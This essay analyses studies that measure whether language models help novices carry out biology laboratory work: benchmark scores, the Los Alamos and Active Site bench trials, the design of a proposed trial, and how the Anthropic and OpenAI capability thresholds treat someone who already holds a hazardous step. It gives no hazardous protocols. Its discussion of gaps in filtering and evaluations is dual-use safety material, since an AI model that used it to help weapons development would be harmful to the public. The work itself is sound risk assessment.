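### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of the eight sets came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to measure practical laboratory knowledge, especially the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It is a written test of diagnosis, which seems to be the skill a model can best supply. SecureBio (2026) describes 322 questions, many with pictures, on methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material.

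Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false one, which is why even experts score low. Five statements allow 32 selections, so a blind guess would succeed about 3% of the time.

The human scores below come from Zhang and colleagues, who used 60 of the questions. The 2025 scores for models working alone come from *Biological weapons development*, a TakeOverBench web page that tracks such results. The 2026 scores come from SecureBio, and the newer one is from its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

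| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Experts with the internet only | 22.2% |
| Novices with models | 27.7% |
| o3 alone (April 2025) | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone (November 2025) | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 alone (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone (June 2026) | about 54% |

Novices with models scored higher than experts, but they had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The novices scored well below o3 alone, although o3 was one of the models they could use. Many tried to check the models' answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more tended to do better. A beginner who cannot tell good advice from bad rejects some of the good advice when trying to check it.

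The scores of models working alone may overstate how well a filtered model would do. The test covers a subject very close to the hazards developers want to remove, so a broad filter would probably take out some of the papers a model needs to answer it. The same study includes another SecureBio test, on basic molecular biology techniques, which is a better guide to the ordinary steps. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60% on it, while in the trial novices with models scored 25.3%, experts 32.5% and the best model alone 49.2%. So the models of 2025 could already answer questions about ordinary laboratory work better than the experts, but novices could not get all of that information out of them.

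Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says benchmarks are the only evaluations that are easy to compare over time and between companies. That is a good reason to use them, but a written question supplies observations that someone in a lab would have to make unaided.

### The task where everyone had the paper

Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology design task, also done on a computer. All 15 participants received the published paper the task was based on and had up to two hours to study it, then up to 11 hours to complete six parts in order. Participants without models averaged 0.582 out of 1 and those with models averaged 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant.

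Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had less to add because participants had been given the paper, so they only had to interpret one document instead of searching the literature. Across the trial, 93.5% of participants with models used them for research, and on this task much of the research was already done.

This is the closest published test of how much a model helps someone who already has the hazardous step, and its result favours the harmlessness argument. The participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, but once they had the key document, they did about as well without a model as with one. If that were generally true, a filtered model would add little for people who already had the removed step, even beginners.

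With so few participants, though, the result is imprecise. If the researchers divided them evenly, each group had seven or eight people. If individual scores typically differed from the average by about 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for the models' effect would run from a loss of 0.27 to a gain of 0.18. A moderate gain could easily have gone unnoticed, though a very large one would probably have been visible. One was visible on another computer task with 15 participants, where the average score was 0.167 without models and 0.778 with them.

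Nobody attempted the virology task without the paper, either. The researchers compared it with other tasks on which models had helped, but those tasks differed in many ways, so models might not have helped on this one even if participants had needed to find the paper themselves. On another of the computer tasks, there was no uplift for a different reason, which was that both groups scored zero.

The paper also contained more than the missing step, because it documented the whole system on which the task was based. It was like a foundry's full account of how it casts its bells, including the alloy recipe. Someone with only the recipe would still need to learn about moulds and pouring, so a model would help them more. The trial may therefore understate how much a model would help someone who has only the missing step.

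The score of 0.582 is the average share of the available marks, which doesn't mean that the participants could have finished the job. If 0.582 were the chance of getting each of the six parts right, and the parts were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be only about 4%. Marks aren't probabilities, so this is only an illustration of how people can earn more than half the marks and still fail nearly every time. A better adviser might still help them a lot.

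The task had other flaws, which affect the result to different degrees:

- The instructions for human participants accidentally left out a section on which three of the ten marking criteria for the last part depended. The researchers marked people on the other seven. Both groups had the same incomplete instructions, so this mainly spoils the comparison between people and models working alone.
- When the researchers ran four models on the task by themselves, two refused most or all of the prompts. Similar refusals would have made the models less useful to participants than an open-weight model with its refusals removed.
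- The researchers did not give the models the paper. Unless participants pasted it into the conversation, they were getting advice from a model that had to find the relevant literature for itself, and its advice might have conflicted with the document in front of them.
- Nobody had to carry out the design in a laboratory. The task could not show whether a model would have helped with the practical problems that come afterwards.

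The lack of a shared document matters most for a filtered model. "Deep Ignorance" found in an open-book test that filtered models could answer questions about a passage in the prompt, so someone with the key piece would get more help by showing the model everything they had. A trial could miss much of this benefit if its participants didn't do so.

### Beginners with the material in hand

The second study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. The researchers randomly assigned five of them to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet.

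Both groups received the equipment, the supplies and the prepared genetic material that the bacteria needed to make the protein. Participants weren't taught how to prepare the genetic material, but they could carry out the remaining steps without knowing how. Each participant had two attempts.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and model |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
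| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with the model did better on every measure, but only ten people took part, and only four of them finished on the first attempt. If the model made no difference, a random division would still put at least three of those four in the model's group about one time in four. The gap also narrowed when people could try again, as it did for the beginner bell founder with ten attempts, so the model may mostly have helped people succeed sooner.

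When participants in the study got stuck, an expert gave them brief help so that they could continue. This probably hid some of the model's effect, because people without a model had human help when a model might have been useful. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that this makes the success rate without a model hard to interpret. They also conclude that the procedure was too easy to reveal much uplift, because most people in the control group eventually finished.

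Their observations show some of the ways a model can fail to help. In early trials, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on machines that had none. Volunteers found the speech and video distracting and mostly used text instead. The o1 model largely avoided inventing buttons, but its answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down. A person who already had the key piece would lose time in the same way.

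One of the two studies suggests no uplift and the other suggests a little. Both are too small to settle the question, and they supplied different things. A paper can explain much of the work around the key step, while someone given a prepared sample still has to learn all of it, so a model would plausibly add more in the second case. A much larger laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site gives better evidence about beginners doing laboratory work, but it did not compare people who had been given a particular missing step with people who had not.

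### The missing experiment

To measure how much a filtered model helps people who already have the step it wasn't taught, researchers would need to vary separately whether participants receive the step and which model they can use. There would be six groups, since participants would either receive the step or not, and would have no model, a filtered model or an unfiltered one. The task could be harmless, such as casting a bell, in which case the researchers would give half of the participants the alloy recipe. They could then compare the groups' results.

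| Recipe | Groups compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Filtered model and no model | Uplift to holders |
| Withheld | Filtered model and no model | Uplift to people without the step, which should be near zero if the argument is right |
| Withheld | Unfiltered model and filtered model | How much the filter prevents |
| Supplied | Unfiltered model and filtered model | How much the filter damages help with the other steps |

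The virology task and the Los Alamos pilot each covered only two of the six groups. Everyone in those two groups had the key piece; one group used an unfiltered model and the other used no model. "Deep Ignorance" compared filtered and unfiltered models but had no human users. Combining the results can't fill the gaps because the tasks, models and people differed.

The groups without the recipe would also show how often people find it on their own. If many of them found it through a web search, lacking it was never much of a barrier. If the filtered model helped them rediscover it by experiment, the second row of the table would show a gain, contrary to the harmlessness argument.

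Training a capable filtered model for the experiment would be expensive. Researchers could avoid the cost by choosing a step that nobody has published, because existing models would lack it just as a filtered model would. For example, participants could be asked to reproduce the unusual tone that a foundry's secret alloy gives its bells. For the groups with an "unfiltered" model, the researchers could put the alloy's recipe in the model's hidden instructions, so that anyone who asked for it would get it. This version would not reproduce the damage that a real filter does to related knowledge, so it would probably make the filtered model look more helpful than it is.

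The trial would also need to include metalworkers who have never cast a bell. They may have more to gain than complete beginners, so testing only beginners would provide little evidence about how much a model helps metalworkers. Each participant could do some tasks with a model and others without one, as in Zhang and colleagues' test with written questions. This would remove much of the variation between people. The researchers couldn't do the same with the recipe, because people who have read it can't then be tested as if they hadn't.

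### How many people would it take?

Suppose that 5% of holders succeed without a model, and the researchers want to know whether a filtered model raises this to 10%. By convention, they would accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none and want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. That 80% is the study's power. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

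n = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 432

The 7.85 comes from the chosen error rate and power. The bracket measures the expected chance variation, and the denominator is the square of the difference the researchers hope to see. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives about 435 people per group. Six groups would need more than 2,600 people, each spending days or weeks on the task.

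Bigger effects are easier to detect. About 75 people in each group would be enough to distinguish a 5% chance of success from a 20% chance. For the beginner in the invented bell example, whose chance rose from 6% to 41%, fewer than 25 in each group would be enough. A modest trial could therefore rule out a dramatic uplift, but it could easily miss a doubling from a low starting point, which would still matter if the procedure were dangerous enough.

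Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by scoring the intermediate steps. If a holder has four steps left and each is equally hard, an overall success rate of 5% means a chance of about 47% at each step, and a rate of 10% means about 56%. Telling 47% from 56% on a single step takes nearly 490 people per group, so scoring only one step would not reduce the number needed. But each person can supply four results, and if those results are independent, averaging them cuts the requirement to about 120 people per group.

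The saving is smaller if people who do well at one step tend to do well at the others. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two steps, detecting the same improvement at each step would take about 230 people per group. Measuring quality on a scale may help further. A bell that is slightly flat and one that barely rings would both fail a pass-or-fail test, but the difference between them is evidence about whether the advice was good.

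For this to work, everyone has to attempt every step. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into independent segments, so that a participant who fails at one can still try the next. In the bell trial, someone whose mould cracked would get a sound one before the pour. Without the replacement, only people who were good at making moulds would reach the pour, and the researchers would learn little about anyone else. They could also use the segment results to see where a model helps, which they couldn't learn from a single overall success rate.

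Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal significance tests make little sense for such studies because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much. They prefer to record the mistakes people make and how they use the model. That was sensible with ten participants, and it is how they noticed the red buttons. But a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the effect is, and only a bigger trial can give a useful estimate.

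Segment scores can't fully replace a test of the whole procedure. A participant who receives a fresh mould never faces the problems that a slightly damp one would cause, and multiplying average scores across steps can give a very inaccurate estimate of how many people would finish. The researchers could have everyone do the separate segments, to find out whether and where the model helps, and have a smaller number cast a whole bell without any replacements.

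## Do models help beginners at the laboratory bench?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of language models in a physical laboratory. Access to models did not raise the share of beginners who completed a set of three tasks, but beginners with access got further through most of the individual tasks.

### How the trial worked

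Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were in biological subjects. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

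The participants began with a warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a low-risk virus. These stand in for the main stages of a procedure that could be dangerous with a different virus. A fifth task was measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA.

Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

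The group with models could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, including OpenAI's o3 and, near the end, GPT-5. The safety classifiers that normally block hazardous requests were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using a language model before the random assignment. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, so they could not choose a more favourable one afterwards.

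### Few people finished in either group

Success rates for the individual tasks come from Hong and colleagues and from Active Site's plain summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
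| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five without models and four with them. Two more successes in the model group would have put that group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

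Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17.5%. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

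The clearest gain was in growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, where 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without. The researchers compared the groups on several tasks, so one result near the threshold is not very surprising.

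The results also show why multiplying average success rates can mislead. People had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who succeeded at both the virus and DNA tasks had completed all three core tasks. If success at those two tasks were independent, about two people in each group would have completed all three. Five people in the internet group and four in the model group did, which suggests that the same people tended to do well at both tasks. Multiplying the rates would also have wrongly predicted more finishers in the model group.

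Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. On the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% chance that it is above 1. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less confidence than the measure they had registered.

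For the actual sequence of core tasks, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. It would therefore be wrong to cube 1.42 and conclude that models make someone 2.9 times as likely to complete three tasks.

### Getting further without finishing

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and recorded how many people completed each. The model group did better at 21 of them, all but the last step of assembling DNA. Active Site's summary divides the tasks into 17 steps instead, and the model group did better at 16.

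These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches a later step in a task has already passed the earlier ones, so a single early advantage can carry through the whole sequence. A better measure is how far each person got. For each task, the researchers estimated that people with models were more likely to reach a later step, with a probability between 81% and 96% that this advantage was real. They had also registered in advance an intermediate milestone for each task, usually fairly late in the procedure. More people in the model group reached it on every task except producing the virus, where slightly fewer did.

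Part of the advantage came early, because more people with models started each task. Novices had a similar early advantage in RAND's trial of cyberattacks, and in the small Los Alamos pilot a model seemed mainly to help people succeed sooner.

Getting further can matter even when someone does not finish, because some of the people who got further might have finished with another eight weeks. We can't tell from the trial how many would have, since they might also have stopped at the same hard step as everyone else.

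### Someone who already has the missing step

The trial provides evidence about ordinary laboratory work, which someone who already has the hazardous step would still have to do. It did not measure how much a filtered model helps such a person, because it used unfiltered models and gave no participant a hazardous step.

According to the harmlessness argument, people with the removed step could manage the rest without a model. In this trial, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, so that step was often manageable for beginners with a laboratory, materials and eight weeks. Fewer than one in five succeeded at assembling DNA or producing the virus, and 93% did not complete the set. If a beginner still needs these steps, having the removed step would not make them self-sufficient, at least within 156 hours.

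That leaves a lot of room for help, but the models of 2025 provided little. If a beginner already had the removed step and needed exactly these three tasks to finish, the estimated ratio of 1.32 would raise the chance of success from the internet group's 6.6% to about 8.7%, a gain of two percentage points. The interval around the ratio corresponds to anything from a loss of two points to a gain of nine.

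A filtered model might give less help than this, because a broad filter removes some of the ordinary biology near the hazardous subject. Someone who already has a document describing the key step might get more help than the participants did, because they can show it to the model. The trial tested only beginners. People with some laboratory experience would start with more manual skill and could judge the advice better, so the estimate should not be applied to them.

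The organisers also provided the building, equipment and materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous procedure. Someone working alone would have to arrange the facilities and supplies and connect the tasks, which would lower the chance of success with or without a model. Models might help with some of those extra steps, but the trial does not show by how much.

### Wrong advice or unpractised hands?

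The small effect has two main explanations. The models may have given poor advice, in which case better models should help beginners more. Or the advice may have been good but beginners lacked the manual skill to use it, and better advice would then make little difference.

The strongest evidence of bad advice comes from the November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. Rodriguez and colleagues counted again how many people had a workable plan for the DNA task, a choice they could make entirely at a computer. Of the 77 people in the model group, 17 never requested any materials. Another 27 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, often after requesting several alternatives, and four used the right materials with an unsuitable method. The remaining 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded.

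Better advice at this point could have made a large difference. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded as often as those 29 did, about 25 people, or 32% of the model group, would have completed the task. The actual rates were 16% in the model group and 18% in the internet group. This estimate of 32% is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that nobody can know whether the people with a wrong plan would have failed anyway.

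Other evidence fits the same explanation. Hong and colleagues found that people with models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People seem to have benefited more when the models gave them reliable step-by-step instructions, as they did for growing cells.

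According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes. They also handle badly written questions much better than models from mid-2025 did, which matters because beginners often describe problems badly. The researchers think a trial with newer models could find a larger effect, but their evidence is about the quality of the advice, not what beginners would do with it.

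Manual skill still mattered. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan failed to assemble the DNA, and only 18% of the model group produced the virus. Even if everyone in that group had assembled the DNA, no more than 18% could have completed all three core tasks unless the models also gave better help with the virus. An 18% completion rate would still be nearly three times the internet group's actual rate.

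Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model. A video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in words. The ratings support the view that beginners needed demonstrations more than explanations. YouTube also makes the baseline stronger, because anyone with an internet connection can watch the same videos.

In the internet group, 55% of people taught themselves to grow cells. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult because it depends on clean technique and on judging the cells by eye, both of which biologists usually learn from a mentor. When people can watch a demonstration and try repeatedly, eight weeks may be enough to learn some skills that specialists consider tacit.

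Some findings fit either explanation. People who used the models more did not do clearly better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to analyse. More advice may not improve manual skill, or the advice may have been wrong. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a strong link between heavy use and success. Between the second and eighth weeks, people using the models became less confident in them, while people without models became more convinced that they were missing out. The users may have been disappointed by errors or by how little written advice could help them.

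People may also not have used the models well. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More practice could therefore increase the benefit even without better models.

On balance, bad advice explains much of the failure at assembling DNA, and difficult practical work explains more of the failure at producing the virus. Better models should help first with choices and diagnosis. For holders, it matters which of those choices they have already made. Someone who already knows exactly which materials and method to use would avoid the mistake that stopped 31 people in the model group, but would still face the practical work, at which at most about 41% of the beginners with a workable plan succeeded. There is no matching figure here for people without models, so this does not show how much the models contributed.

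### What forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result before they had seen it. The group included specialists in biosecurity and virology, as well as "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
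| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated how well beginners would do, and especially how much the models would help them. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest from the result, though their median is uncertain because there were only 17 of them.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and thirty did not change it. Most did not treat the trial as decisive. This is reasonable because the trial tested one kind of user and only part of what such an outbreak would require.

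The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the model group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The 2026 figure is barely above the internet group's 2025 result, so they expected almost no benefit from another year of progress. They relied on the trial's original results, in which manual skill seemed to account for more of the difficulty than it did in the later recount. The recount is a good reason to expect more than 7%, but it does not provide a new forecast.

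### Are newer models better laboratory assistants?

No published bench trial appears to have tested beginners with models from 2026. The newer evidence comes mostly from models working alone on written or computer-based tasks, so it reflects the quality of their advice more than people's ability to use it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives some reason to expect useful advice from models at the bench. The most advanced models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about failed experiments. In mid-2025, models also surpassed experts for the first time on questions that included images, such as a photograph of a contaminated sample. The questions imitated what a beginner would ask, so they were closer to laboratory work than an exam written in specialist language.

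The institute also found that models could retrieve the parts of a DNA design from online databases but struggled to put them together in the right order. Many people in the Active Site trial failed at a similar problem.

The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan as non-experts with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). It also reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The trial in Boston found no clear link between use and success. Heavy use may have helped the institute's participants, but motivated people may also have asked more questions and worked harder, or people who got further may have had more to ask about. The institute's report gives no success rates for the bench tasks,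 so it is impossible to say how much the models added.

Newer tests focus more closely on the judgements that laboratory workers make. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratories' records and asked AI agents (models that can work through files and use tools by themselves) what the laboratory should do next. They checked each answer against about 20 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

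GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, meeting about 41% of the criteria. The five agents tested were much better at identifying what a measurement showed (47%) than at choosing, committing or ranking (21%). None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. So a model might correctly describe the holes in a failed bell casting and still recommend the wrong change for the next attempt.

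Reilly and colleagues then took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint for each. The hint pointed to evidence the model already had without stating the answer, and the model made the right decision all five times. Its earlier errors apparently came from overlooking relevant evidence rather than from lacking knowledge. A user who already knows part of the field might be able to give such hints, and so get more from the same model than a beginner, who usually could not.

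That test was very small, with one run per decision, and whoever wrote the hints already knew the right answers. Some decisions the test doesn't reward could also be reasonable in a laboratory. Gamow Labs, which produced LabBench, offers to supply AI developers with more such tasks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that current models need them. Most of the decisions came from original research in drug discovery and genomics. Someone repeating a well-known procedure has fewer new experiments to design, so LabBench probably understates how useful a model would be for routine work.

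OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces BioBasicsBench, a test closer to that routine work. In its 100 tasks, an agent interprets raw data from everyday experiments, including failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Older tests often use charts that scientists selected for publication, which may hide this ambiguity. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but says that models still fall short in some respects. OpenAI designed the test and used it to judge its own models, and the tasks begin only after someone has collected the data.

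*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test by Sequitur Research that measures how much of a simulated laboratory procedure on harmless organisms GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. A simulation can expose planning errors, but it doesn't test how well the model helps a beginner who has unsteady hands or gives an incomplete description of what went wrong.

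Newer models are not always better at biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models, with no clear jump in biological ability. The model was already highly capable, so this does not contradict the finding that models from 2026 avoid mistakes made in mid-2025. But a new trial may not need the very latest model to be informative.

### Why bench trials fall behind

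METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the personal conclusions of one of the people who ran the Active Site trial. Four new leading models came out while participants were still in the laboratory. The trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, while developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

The author thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, an older biology test unrelated to Reilly and colleagues' LabBench. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is fairly cheap. Trials with experts would be harder because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

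According to the METR post, a trial may also underestimate what people could eventually do with a model. Participants can be slow to learn how to use it, and other developers may take months to build tools that make it more useful. The post recommends treating trials as one source of evidence among several, and preparing safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

One proposal is to run a large trial about every six months and use faster written tests for models released in between. If a trial found a problem, the company could then tighten the model's safeguards. The author limits this proposal to releases that are at least partly reversible. A developer cannot tighten the safeguards on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a filtered open-weight model would have to go through the trial before release.

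## Should help with the ordinary steps count against a filtered model?

Large AI developers publish safety policies with capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company applies stronger safeguards. A threshold for biological weapons specifies the kind of help and who receives it. Its wording and the company's choice of people to test determine whether it covers someone who has the hazardous step but lacks the ordinary ones.

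### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.

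CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and the support of people who recently earned doctorates at top universities. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

On a plain reading, CB-1 covers a holder with a basic technical background. It requires the model to help the person significantly, but not to supply the hardest part. The beginner with the alloy recipe, whose chance of casting a bell rose from 6% to 41%, would easily qualify.

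A test of the threshold could still miss this beginner. If testers recruited ordinary science graduates, hardly any would have the removed step, and the rest would fail with or without the model. If the 940 people without the recipe in the earlier example were also beginners, the model would raise the average beginner's chance of success by less than 2 percentage points, even though it raised the chance of those with the recipe by 35. Testers would have to give participants the removed step to find the larger effect.

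CB-2 rarely applies to helping someone who already has the hazardous step, because it covers only help that replaces scarce expertise, and this person wants help with the common steps. A filtered model could explain every ordinary step very well without reaching CB-2, unless the developer had removed the wrong step and left the scarce expertise in the model.

Some people fit neither description well. A trained technician who has the hazardous step for a known weapon has more than a basic background but is not developing anything new. If a model's advice was useful to such technicians but too hard for beginners to follow, the model could add to the risk without clearly reaching either threshold.

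The policy also makes recommendations for the whole industry, one of which would cover the technician. At the CB-1 level, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that using their products or stealing their models' weights (parameters) will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer would have to argue that the model itself adds little to the risk.

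Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2 in May, saying that the new version better tracked the threat that concerned it. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, the earlier version was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic regarded the change as a clarification. But the earlier wording would have better fitted people who already have the hazardous step, because a team of experts who have it can get a lot of assistance from a model without the model replacing any of them.

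### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying a model that reaches the High level. For a model that reaches the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

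*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 revision, quotes the High level for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. "Counterfactual" means the help has to change what the person can do compared with that baseline.

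Helping someone with basic training who already has the hazardous step could therefore count as High, but only if that person couldn't have finished with the tools of 2021. If they could have, as the harmlessness argument assumes, a filtered model is below High. Anyone who doubts that assumption will want to see a test with people who already have the step.

*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the general definition of the Critical level, which is for models that could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Someone who combines a known hazardous step with ordinary laboratory work is following an existing pathway, so helping them would not make a model Critical.

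| Threshold | Person helped | Threat | Does it cover a holder who lacks the remaining steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Basic technical background | Known | Yes, if the holder has only basic training |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced team | New | Rarely, because the help must replace scarce expertise |
| OpenAI, High | Basic relevant technical background | Known | Yes, if the holder could not have finished with the tools of 2021 |
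| OpenAI, Critical (general definition) | Not specified | New pathways to severe harm | No, if the holder follows a known route |

Public discussion has mostly been about people with little scientific knowledge. In 2025, when OpenAI expected its next models to reach the High level, Fortune (2025) described the company's concern as "novice uplift", meaning help that lets such people create dangerous weapons. Filtering works well against most of them.

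### What Anthropic found in its own models

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which was for general use and had extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which was for vetted users. In the system card, the report on a model's tests that developers publish at release, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

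Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. The model was still below the CB-2 threshold, which is about replacing world-class experts rather than helping them. It could not replace most of them because it was weak at open-ended idea generation and at recovering from critical errors.

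Outside experts rated some fairly ordinary help highly. In chemistry, they put the model at or near specialist level in a few areas, including following standard procedures and correcting known failures. It also helped with practical planning, covering things that a scientific expert would miss. A filter that removed hazardous science would probably leave much of this help in place.

The tests also suggest that people with more expertise get more from the model. In chemistry, Anthropic found that the quality of the model's scientific work matched the user's level of expertise. This counts against the assumption that capable people hardly need help. However, people without the relevant expertise also did better with the model than with only the internet.

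In another exercise, six teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models, worked on protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the specialist teams, which would happen one time in five if the six teams were equally good. Anthropic took the result as a sign that the model had made up for the difference in specialist knowledge. The teams took 16 hours to do work that the graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

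The non-specialists in that exercise had general skills but lacked specialist knowledge. Someone who already has the hazardous step and needs help with the others may instead lack general skills, so a filtered model might not help them as much. The exercise also ended with a written plan, which nobody had to carry out.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, also treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to run larger tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

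None of these models had the hazardous step filtered out, so the judgements cover everything a model could contribute, and we can't tell how much of the help would remain in a filtered version. Anthropic does expect experts to benefit, so a developer cannot dismiss help to people who already have the step just because they are capable. But the judgements do not show that a filtered model would reach CB-1, or that a filter would keep a model like Mythos 5 below it.

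### The case for counting the help

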